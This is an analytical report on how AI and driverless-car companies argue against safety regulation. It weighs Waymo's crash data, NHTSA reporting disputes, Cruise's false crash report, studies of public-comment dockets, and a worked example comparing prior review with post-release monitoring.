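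The record is also not good evidence of how safe Waymo's cars would be on unfamiliar roads. During the study period, its driverless cars did not use freeways, and nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, so the study provides little evidence about driving in a Detroit winter. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

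Fatal crashes are the hardest to assess because they are rare. Human drivers in the study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, the expected number over Waymo's 50 million miles is

4,895 / 222 billion × 50 million ≈ 1.1.

Waymo's cars had none. But a driver no safer than the average human would also have had none about a third of the time.

Waymo's total had reached about 271 million miles by June 2026. At the same rate as before, human drivers would average about six fatal crashes over that distance. Zero fatal crashes for Waymo would be strong evidence that its cars cause fewer deaths. Two would be weaker evidence, since average human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the newer miles are on similar roads. Waymo's public figures combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, which are common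 enough to compare. The company reports 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. The cars therefore probably save lives too, but these figures don't measure deaths directly.

Crash rates don't capture some dangers. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine, for example, may contribute to a death without crashing. In a 2026 letter, NHTSA told developers that a vehicle that can't safely deal with emergency crews endangers the public (Holland & Knight, 2026). NHTSA asked them to propose solutions but did not set a standard.

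### Requests to report less

When NHTSA asked to extend the crash-reporting order in 2026, it received 14 comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected to continuing the order "in its current form" because of the cost of reporting and the quality of the data. It did not claim that the reports made anyone less safe.

On quality, the Alliance correctly pointed out that a count of crashes means little without the number of vehicles or miles driven. It used this point to argue for less reporting, but the point supports more reporting, because companies could largely fix the problem by publishing their mileage. The Alliance didn't suggest this, though IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make companies report their mileage every month for each location.

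NHTSA estimated that the order would take 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year. That averages about 175 hours per company, or roughly one month of one employee's time, though large companies would need much more. The Alliance replied that its members also have to review crashes that turn out not to be reportable, and cited about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year that manufacturers had submitted under other rules. This objection is fair, but the Alliance gave no estimate of its own for the hours.

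The Alliance then asked NHTSA to end all reports on Level 2 systems, among other changes, arguing that the agency would still hear about defects through consumer complaints and other mandatory reports. NHTSA refused, saying that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The Alliance also wanted the order to cover a crash only if the system had been on in the five seconds before it, as in European practice, rather than the 30 seconds before it. Under that change, a company would no longer have to report a crash in which the system handed control back to an inattentive driver eight seconds before the collision. NHTSA kept the 30-second period to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about who is in control.

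The Alliance's request to drop minor crashes had more support. IIHS also wanted the reporting threshold to match what people report to the police, and it had discarded 78 percent of the crashes in its sample as too minor. But NHTSA left the whole order unchanged in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It also rejected the mileage proposal, because it uses the order to find defects and not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Researchers who want to test the industry's main safety claim will therefore still depend on companies to volunteer half the data, which a company with a poor record has little reason to do.

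Confidentiality limits the reports further. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written description of the crash. These are some of the most useful details for working out what went wrong. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had removed information from nearly all the descriptions, and some were entirely blank. IIHS asked NHTSA to ban complete redactions. The agency answered that federal law prevents it from releasing genuine business secrets, but said it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

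Tesla has opposed both having to report crashes and having the details published. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the reporting requirement that Tesla opposed. In 2025 Tesla asked a federal judge to stop NHTSA from giving The Washington Post withheld details of its crashes, arguing that competitors could use them. Tesla reasonably complains that raw crash counts are biased against it, because its cars automatically send it data about crashes that other manufacturers might miss, but publishing less about each crash doesn't correct that bias.

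The industry had earlier cited the same data as a reason to trust the industry. AVIA, the Alliance and other groups wrote in a letter to the Transportation Department, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that NHTSA's existing data collection gave the public access to safety data on automated vehicles. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a regulation, which will give the Alliance, which had asked for a full notice-and-comment process, another chance to make its case.

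### Cruise's false report

NHTSA declined in 2026 to require independent verification of the reports, partly because verification would delay them. It said it compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. The agency already knew that a company might leave out the most important fact about a crash, because Cruise had done so in 2023.

On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise knew about the dragging by the next day but left it out of its report to NHTSA.

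California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon halted its driverless service nationwide. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a month later.

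The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, but the case shows why a mandatory report is better evidence than a comment. The order specified what Cruise had to report, and investigators could check that report against footage from the car's cameras. A comment has no required contents, so Cruise would have broken no reporting duty if it had written to NHTSA in support of looser vehicle standards and left out the dragging. But a company that invented crash figures for a comment could also be prosecuted, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give an agency false facts, even in an unsworn statement.

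## What studies of whole dockets have found

The best-known comments tend to come from large companies or from groups that journalists quoted, so researchers have to study entire dockets to find out how companies usually support their arguments. A docket can hold thousands of comments, and researchers now use language models for much of the reading. These studies show what kind of evidence companies send to regulators, but they don't test whether a safety argument is true. Research on other industries adds some evidence about how often agencies change a rule after those industries comment.

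### How many sources companies cite

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets, run by 10 agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to an official response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They dropped submissions shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. Individuals had written most of the short submissions, so the study describes those who commented at some length, not everyone who took part.

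The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find citations in each comment, including links, footnotes and reference lists. To test it, they marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. About 82 percent of the citing sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90 percent of those the researchers had marked. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model was less accurate on one group's comments than on another's.

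Longer comments contain more citations, so a raw count would mostly reflect length. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how many citations each type of commenter would include in a comment of the same length. The model also adjusts for organisations that cite heavily wherever they comment, and for dockets whose questions call for more sources. It predicts about four citations in a company's comment of typical length. The other estimates in the table are that figure multiplied by each group's ratio.

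| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length | Ratio to companies (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) |

The differences among the top four groups were not statistically significant, but all four clearly cited more than companies did. Companies also relied heavily on websites. For every 100 websites companies cited, the model predicts about 32 government documents, 17 research articles and six legal sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

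Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, but cited research articles about as often as the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which associations make the legal case for their members. That would suit the duplication argument, which requires pointing to existing rules. A regulator who wants to know what evidence an industry has offered should therefore read both the companies' and the associations' comments.

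### Companies' own research, and a comparison with tobacco and food

Tran and colleagues had reason to expect that companies would rely on their own work, and they cite studies of other industries. Lauber and colleagues (2021) found that food companies did this more than other commenters in consultations on preventing non-communicable diseases. Hemmerich and colleagues (2017) found that, in comments on the FDA's tobacco rules, opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

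In the AI dockets, by contrast, about half of the companies' comments cited something the company itself had produced, but this share did not differ reliably from other groups'. Of 779 commenters, the 38 who cited themselves most accounted for 54.8 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, nine universities and six trade associations.

About 40 percent of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with about 16 percent for companies. These figures contradict the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that business commenters most often refer to their own research. The true gap may be smaller, because the method identifies who wrote a research article more reliably than who wrote a website, and could easily miss a company's link to its own blog.

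Preprints, papers released before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of all citations to research. No type of commenter used them at a reliably different rate after adjustment for comment length and differences between organisations. However, when companies cited their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 works, and the researchers present it as a lead for further study.

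This finding is the closest the AI data come to the tobacco pattern, but citing preprints is a weaker sign of poor evidence in AI than it might be in other fields. AI researchers of all kinds publish preprints, and 43.5 percent of those that commenters cited later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the others were too recent to have had much chance of doing so.

The comparison with tobacco is also uneven because Hemmerich and colleagues compared opponents of a rule with its supporters, while Tran and colleagues compared types of organisation and didn't record which side each took. Tran and colleagues' company category covers all kinds of businesses, so it can include both AI vendors and customers whom a faulty product would harm. If vendors who oppose a rule choose weaker sources than everyone else, an average across all companies could hide the difference.

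### What a citation count misses

Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources. A company might cite a study to support its claim, to dispute the study or to define a term, and each would count as one citation. A cited website could be a careful technical report or a sales page. A civil society group that cites 30 sources may have picked all 30 from one side of a debate.

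This makes the study's boldest interpretation doubtful. The researchers borrow two terms from the science policy scholar Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow an official's choices, and an "honest broker" uses it to widen them. The researchers call civil society groups honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and companies issue advocates because they cite few. But they acknowledge that their data don't show which policies a comment endorses. An advocacy group with a large research budget would look like an honest broker by this measure.

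Counting citations also misses companies' unpublished data, which is the evidence they are best placed to give. If a hospital software company sent the FDA its own failure rates, its comment might cite nothing and still be the most useful one in the docket. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which found that they valued data and technical recommendations. A comment with few citations can therefore still contain substantial evidence. But companies seldom supplied such data in the dockets on medical devices, open weights and the Action Plan, so unpublished figures probably don't explain most of the gap.

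The researchers conclude that comments alone give little support to fears of information capture. Their result counts against the idea that companies put more technical references on each page than other commenters do. It is weaker evidence about volume, because the regression compares comments of equal length and the researchers had already removed supplementary attachments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes earlier research in which organised interests submitted "massive comments" that seemed intended to build a record for later lawsuits. A company could gain an advantage from such comments even with an ordinary number of citations per page.

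### Sorting comments by topic

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) studied the responses to the White House's request for comments on the AI Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues had sorted the responses by worldview, but this study used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on their lives, and other groups wrote more about how to develop it. The finished plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

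That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the White House had already asked about removing burdens on companies. Shared topics also don't show agreement, since Anthropic and OpenAI used much the same vocabulary about compulsory testing but disagreed about it. This was less of a problem in Tallberg and colleagues' study of the EU AI Act, because their respondents had all rated the same statements.

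Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a tool and applied it to 4,322 submissions on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on matters such as manipulative design and subscription traps. A language model assigned each passage to one of seven expected topics or proposed a new one, and had to copy out the words that justified its choice. The researchers then searched for these quotations in the source text and matched 99.1 percent of them.

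The option of adding topics made it possible to include concerns that a fixed list would have missed. About 11 percent of the results fell outside the seven categories, including complaints about age verification and about game publishers that shut down the servers their games need.

An official could use a tool like this to find every passage in which a business association mentions age checks and read the associations' reasons in their own words. The match rate shows that the quotations are genuine, but not that the model chose the right topic or found every relevant passage. Bertaglia and colleagues didn't examine what the Commission did with the submissions.

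All such studies depend on who chose to comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government consultations on AI in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied widely, partly because the governments publicised their requests differently. In Australia, individuals sent 36 percent of the responses and companies about 24 percent. The share of comments supporting a rule is therefore a poor measure of public opinion about it.

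### Do comments change rules?

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence had any effect because many of their 40 dockets had not produced a regulation. Research on influence comes mostly from other fields, and its results conflict. Golden (1998) is among the early studies that, in their account, found little sign of disproportionate business influence. According to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not.

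Later work on financial rules tends to support the second view. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The study found that companies, large investors and professional associations were more likely to see their preferences reflected in the published text. Small investors had some influence, but mostly over rules that the commission never adopted.

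Studies that compare proposed rules with final texts miss abandoned rules, which have no final text. Such a study would leave out NHTSA's withdrawal of AV STEP, the voluntary programme for driverless cars, even though it is one of the clearest effects of industry comments on any AI-related proposal.

According to Tran and colleagues, Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

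This fits the duty to respond that Levin describes. An agency that expects a lawsuit from a large company has good reason to answer that company's objections one by one, especially if it intends to overrule them. A company's name in the explanation of a final rule may therefore show only that officials thought the company might sue. The remaining third of citations did come with a change, but the agency may have made it for other reasons.

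Fan and Yao looked more closely at which parts of a rule change. They took 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 comments, and used software to split the rules into separate obligations, such as an emissions limit or a reporting deadline. They then used a language model to match comments to the obligations they addressed, and compared each obligation with its final version. They obtained usable results for 29 of the rulemakings, with 12,243 proposed obligations.

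Commenters addressed only 684 of these obligations. The EPA revised or dropped 69 percent of those that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. This gap does not establish that the comments had influence, because a controversial proposal may attract many comments and also be thoroughly rewritten for other reasons, such as a court case or a White House review. Within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the confidence interval was 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect.

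Rules also change a great deal without any prompting from the public. By these counts, the EPA revised roughly 6,300 obligations, and researchers could match no public comment to at least nine in ten of them. An analysis published by the Yale Journal on Regulation found that about 57 percent of proposed obligations survived in recognisable form in Treasury rules, but only about 19 percent did in Interior Department rules. A provision that a company asks the Interior Department to change therefore has a fair chance of changing regardless of the request.

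Opposition seemed no more likely than support to lead to a revision. The EPA revised 62 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations drew both opposition and support, which makes the comparison less clear. The measure also shows only whether the text changed, not whether it became stricter or more lenient.

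Fan and Yao then separated changes of wording from changes of substance by asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently. They first used software that measured how similar the two texts were, but it often classed real changes as editing, so they classified the relevant cases by hand. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations where the EPA changed only the wording, and on 57 of the 100 where it changed the substance.

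Taken at face value, this seems to contradict Yackee and Yackee, since organised commenters were more prominent where less changed. But the evidence is thin:

- The researchers had to guess from the title of a submission whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations formed the majority for only four of 111 obligations.
- "Organisation" can include a charity or a city council as well as a company.
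- The pattern was inconclusive within individual rules, so it may reflect which rules organisations choose to comment on.
- More than half of all EPA comments consisted only of an attachment, the format that many organisations use, and the researchers recovered text from just 1,634 attachments in these rulemakings.

The last problem affects all of the study's results, because detailed objections from companies are the comments most likely to be missing. The study therefore supports the claim that agencies often revise rules for other reasons more strongly than the claim that companies lack influence.

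*When Will They Listen?*, a paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change the policy. A vendor who asks an agency to define "significant change" in a rule on software updates is therefore more likely to succeed than one who asks it to exempt safety updates altogether, as OpenAI found in Brussels.

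### Influence outside the docket

Experts on AI policy tend to regard comments as a small part of how companies influence policy. In their 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues showed each expert a list of channels and asked which ones mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials consider a problem, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, which includes comments, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in ten, the management of information in nine, and the industry's social status and its influence over the media in seven each.

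These numbers reflect what informed outsiders noticed, not how well each channel works, and the list may have prompted some answers. But most of the channels they named leave no trace in a docket, and some agenda-setting happens before an agency opens one. For example, no analysis of the Action Plan responses can show who persuaded the White House to ask about burdens on companies.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map these channels from news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as private meetings, political donations and officials who leave to work for companies, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. None of these is a safety argument, which fits what companies mostly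 told the White House in 2025.

The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their method could not have measured it. They chose 25 of the articles from an expert-made collection because those articles concerned the subject. The other 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no match for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

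Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who require a policy that harms the public interest. They count a company's ignoring copyright or privacy law as capture, whether or not any policy changes as a result. Their list of industry tactics includes the claim that regulation unfairly keeps people from AI products, which is close to the lost-benefit argument. Waymo's crash record shows why that classification can mislead. A company may have a commercial motive for saying that a rule delays a safer product, and the product may still be safer.

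The interviews and the docket counts agree fairly well on information overload. Wei and colleagues included it in their framework, but it was not among the six channels that experts mentioned most, and Tran and colleagues found no sign that companies cite unusually large amounts of technical material. The evidence conflicts more on whether companies use their information advantage at all. Few citations might mean that companies don't use it, but a company that withholds its test results would also cite little.

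The docket counts can also miss industry influence over academic research. Tran and colleagues record a self-citation when an author of the cited work belongs to the organisation that wrote the comment. If a trade association cites a university study that a company paid for, that doesn't count as a self-citation. Birhane and colleagues describe how AI companies fund doctoral programmes and pay academics who publish under their university's name. Some research that looks independent in a docket may therefore be industry-funded, although funding alone doesn't make a result wrong.

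Direct lobbying has also grown. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. Dockets can miss direct lobbying, as with OpenAI's 2022 paper to officials, which was not among the submissions to the public consultation on the EU AI Act.

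## When the claim that a rule blocks safer technology holds

A regulator's decision to accept or reject a comment doesn't establish whether the comment is right. Each of the five safety arguments depends on more than one claim, and companies often give evidence for only one of them.

| Argument | What has to be true | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost benefit | The product harms fewer people than what they use now, and the rule is what holds it back | Harm rates for both in the same conditions, and the date on which the company could otherwise have released the product |
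| Update delay | The rule covers the fix and takes longer than the company's own testing, and most updates help | A log of past fixes, with the date each was ready, the date users got it and the harm in between |
| Substitution | Enough people would switch, and the alternative is more dangerous | Usage before and after a similar rule elsewhere, and the same safety tests on both products |
| Duplication | An existing rule already requires the same action against the same fault, and the new one takes staff away from safety work | A comparison of the two rules clause by clause, and staff hours |
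| Disclosure risk | The information helps attackers more than it helps customers and researchers, and attackers can't easily get it elsewhere | A trial in which some testers attack the system with the disclosed document and others without it |

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions for the lost-benefit argument. Waymo's crash data support the first condition, that the technology is safer, but federal vehicle standards did not hold its cars back. A company whose cars have no steering wheel could show that the standards delayed it, but it would need a good crash record of its own. The argument was weaker in the debate over Rule 707 because it relied mostly on well-tested AI that did not exist yet.

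The argument that review delays safer updates worked best for medical devices, where the FDA responded with change control plans. When OpenAI made the argument in Brussels, it fell short because OpenAI gave no estimate of the delay. A regulator would also need to know how often updates make a product worse, because review delays those updates too.

Whether a rule does more harm than good through substitution depends on how many people switch as well as how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 serious harms per 100,000 users, a rule would reduce that to 8, and an unregulated rival causes 20. The rule prevents harm overall only if fewer than one user in six switches to the rival. Meta's warning that foreign models would fill the "vacuum" left by American open models comes closest to supporting the substitution claim, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 later showed that a strong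 Chinese alternative could exist. But neither Meta nor OpenAI, which made a similar point about DeepSeek, showed that a rule would make people switch.

Some governments have accepted a national version of this argument, that safety rules at home let a more dangerous rival win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He agrees that AI creates security problems but argues that they call for stronger rules. The best reply to Abiri is that one country's rules can't restrain another country's developers. But this applies mainly to rules that slow development, and much less to a duty to report accidents.

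EU machinery makers came closest to showing that the AI Act duplicated existing rules. Lawmakers moved their products largely out of the Act, on the condition that the machinery rules gain equivalent requirements. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association made part of the case by naming the clauses it thought already covered monitoring, but none of them required comparing a device's output with later diagnoses.

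No company in these cases met the conditions for the disclosure-risk argument. Google came closest with its warning about a "roadmap" for attackers, but did not report a trial.

### Objections that a better rule would meet

Some companies object to a detail of a rule, and others object to having the rule at all. OpenAI's 2025 complaint about export licences concerned a detail, because a general authorisation for vetted staff would have resolved it. AdvaMed objected to any new AI-specific monitoring framework, however well drafted.

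The strength of the claim that a rule blocks safer technology also depends on the type of rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. The claim can be strong against a ban, but it has little force against a duty to register a model or report an accident, because neither duty keeps a product off the market. A company that opposes such a duty has to argue that it duplicates other rules, risks disclosing sensitive information or costs too much. The distinction is less clear for outside assessments, which are process rules but can delay a release if the company has to wait for the result.

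A rule can also make people less safe by being too weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can reduce safety, while appropriate standards for both companies improve safety and performance. The weak standard could backfire if the creator does less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

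That result is theoretical, but it bears on the EU debate, where Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply an AI model to a high-risk use. If the theory describes the AI industry well, the way to fix a harmful rule of this kind is to also regulate the companies that create the models.

Opposition to a narrow rule can suggest that a company would oppose any rule. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the AI industry, notes in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047, although the bill covered only a very narrow class of advanced models. This is only suggestive, because a company could also oppose a narrow bill for being badly written.

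### When a year of review is worth the wait

A regulator deciding whether to review a product can err by holding back a good one or by letting a bad one through. An invented example shows how to compare these mistakes.

- Current practice causes 1,000 harms a year.
- A new system would cause 600 a year if it works and 2,000 if it doesn't.
- A review takes one year and catches every faulty system.
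- Without a review, a faulty system stays in use for two years.

If the system works, the review costs 400 harms, because people spend a year with the old practice. If the system is faulty, the review avoids 2,000 harms, which is 1,000 extra harms a year for two years. Let q be the probability that the system works. On average, the review costs 400q harms and avoids 2,000(1 − q). The two are equal when

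400q = 2,000(1 − q), so q = 2,000 / 2,400 ≈ 83%.

The review therefore prevents more harms than it causes unless the system has more than about an 83 percent chance of working. At 70 percent, it causes 280 harms and prevents 600, while at 90 percent it causes 360 and prevents 200.

Now suppose that hospitals or companies monitor the system closely and withdraw a faulty one after three months. It then does 250 extra harms instead of 2,000, and the threshold becomes

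400q = 250(1 − q), so q = 250 / 650 ≈ 38%.

If the system has a 70 percent chance of working, the review still results in 280 harms but, with good monitoring, prevents only 75, so releasing the system at once is better. When the chance of working is between 38 and 83 percent, the case against prior review depends on good monitoring.

A company that opposes both review and monitoring weakens its case against each. Without monitoring, faulty products stay in use longer, so review prevents more harm. Monitoring also prevents more harm when there is no review, because more faulty products reach users. Device makers can avoid this problem if they can show that their existing quality systems find faults quickly.

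A company can also ask for a faster review. A three-month review would result in only 100q harms, which raises the threshold to about 95 percent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models before release, points out that companies and regulators both want to reduce the overhead of approval, as long as decisions stay reliable.

The results depend on several assumptions, including that review catches every faulty system. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that an AI model's scores on safety benchmarks do not indicate how it will perform in real use. If review caught only half of the faulty systems, the threshold without monitoring would fall from 83 to about 71 percent.

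The example also assumes that someone can withdraw a faulty system, which is not true of open models. If people kept using a faulty model for five years, the threshold would rise to about 93 percent. Monitoring is little help against a single disaster in the first three months.

Other assumptions could favour either side. The example assumes that the review never rejects a system that works, everyone adopts the new system immediately, monitoring costs nothing, and the prospect of review has no effect on the company. In practice, that prospect might lead one company to test more carefully and another to abandon a useful product. The example also counts every harm equally, whoever suffers it, so a system that helps most patients but injures a small group more often could pass this test and still be unacceptable.

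### How past predictions turned out

The best-known evidence that review can do more harm than good comes from medicines. The FDA already checked new drugs for safety when a 1962 law also required companies to prove that the drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared how many new chemical entities (drugs with a single active compound that nobody had sold before) companies introduced before and after the law. They introduced about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman concluded that consumers had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

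Peltzman's study met strong opposition. According to Reason's *Spotlight*, a sympathetic magazine profile, Senator Gaylord Nelson called hearings at which FDA officials and economists attacked the results. Reason judged that the attacks did Peltzman no harm, and reports that the FDA later began to concede that a "drug lag" existed. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) criticized the study in the economics journal that had printed it. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says policy experts gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to weigh the effects of drug regulation. It adds that the dispute was hard to settle because nobody can know a drug's risks or benefits precisely and people value them differently.

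A fall in the number of new drugs does not by itself show that patients were worse off. Some of the missing drugs may have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those out. Companies might also have found fewer promising compounds in the 1960s for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers need a comparison with a country that did not change its law at the same time. Even so, Peltzman's study makes it hard to dismiss the lost-benefit argument as an industry slogan. It also shows why a regulator should consider how a rule affects patients as well as how it affects the number of products.

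Economists have tested predictions about the cost of rules more often. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, the forecasts of cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high.

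The difference arose because agencies often misjudged how much a rule would achieve. If half the factories ignore a rule, its total cost will be lower than forecast, but so will its benefits. In a working paper with the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give the example of a 1976 rule on coke ovens, on which companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply. A cost below the forecast is therefore not always evidence that warnings about the cost were unfounded.

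These were the agencies' forecasts. The researchers left out industry estimates because companies have a strategic reason to exaggerate. They do cite a 1980 study of pollution controls that compared both kinds of forecast with actual spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent below actual spending to 156 percent above it, and the industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In the debate over acid rain, industry estimates of the cost of removing sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150.

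A company can overestimate the cost of a rule without lying. Companies have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply before a rule is final, so they may quote the price of existing equipment. After the US limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, manufacturers adopted a new process within about a year, and the direct costs were about a quarter of the forecast or less. If companies' protests delay a rule, their forecast can also look worse than it was, because they have had more time to find a cheaper method.

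The comment process can add to the error. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies are quick to tell an agency that its cost estimate is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to correct an estimate that is much too high.

Two later publications are harsher on industry. ChemSec's *Cry wolf* (2015), from a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, accuses many trade associations of systematically exaggerating the cost of environmental rules in order to fight them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) concludes that past rules cost less and brought greater benefits than industry predicted. Both organisations were arguing for regulation, which may have affected the examples they chose.

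The academic evidence also has gaps. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton examined research on 13 significant EPA rules and found that only a few studies provided information about total costs, and that all of the studies had data limitations. Harrington and colleagues warned that their sample contained an unusually large number of market-based rules, such as those with tradable permits, and that agencies nearly always overestimated the cost of these rules.

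This record gives regulators reason to be sceptical when an AI company predicts very high compliance costs. It is much weaker evidence about safety arguments, because none of these studies tested a prediction that a rule would injure people.

### Critics of companies' safety claims

Some critics argue that companies use safety to resist regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe companies using protective technologies to avoid existing rules and to influence future ones.

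One example is Google's 2021 comment on the draft EU AI Act. Google wanted the law to give priority to privacy-enhancing techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the company doesn't collect the raw data. It added that these techniques would make it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or give officials direct access to the data. Federated learning can protect privacy, but it can also prevent a regulator from checking whether the data are biased.

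The researchers' second concern is how companies describe tests of dangerous abilities. In a 2023 comment, OpenAI called the science of such tests "nascent". In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge object that companies also present the tests as rigorous enough to support their own voluntary safety policies.

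The best reply is that both positions can be reasonable, because a company can replace a poor test in its own policy within weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. Yew and Judge also do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. But this reply only supports keeping the details of a test out of the law. Lawmakers could still require companies to test their models and publish the results, while letting them choose the method.

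De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, closely analysed the language of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see how the companies define safety. The companies described it as a continuing process of releasing a system gradually, learning from its use and improving it. They spread responsibility among developers, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable for actual harm.

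This definition makes some safety arguments seem stronger than they are. If releasing a product is part of making it safe, a rule that delays the release appears to delay safety too. But what the company learns from the release doesn't undo any harm it causes people in the first months.

In the companies' defence, some faults appear only in use. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and the FDA has said much the same about medical AI. That is a good reason to monitor products after release, so a company that makes this argument can't easily oppose monitoring. The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether regulators and campaigners spread responsibility just as widely in their own documents. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and that the results may not apply to other companies.

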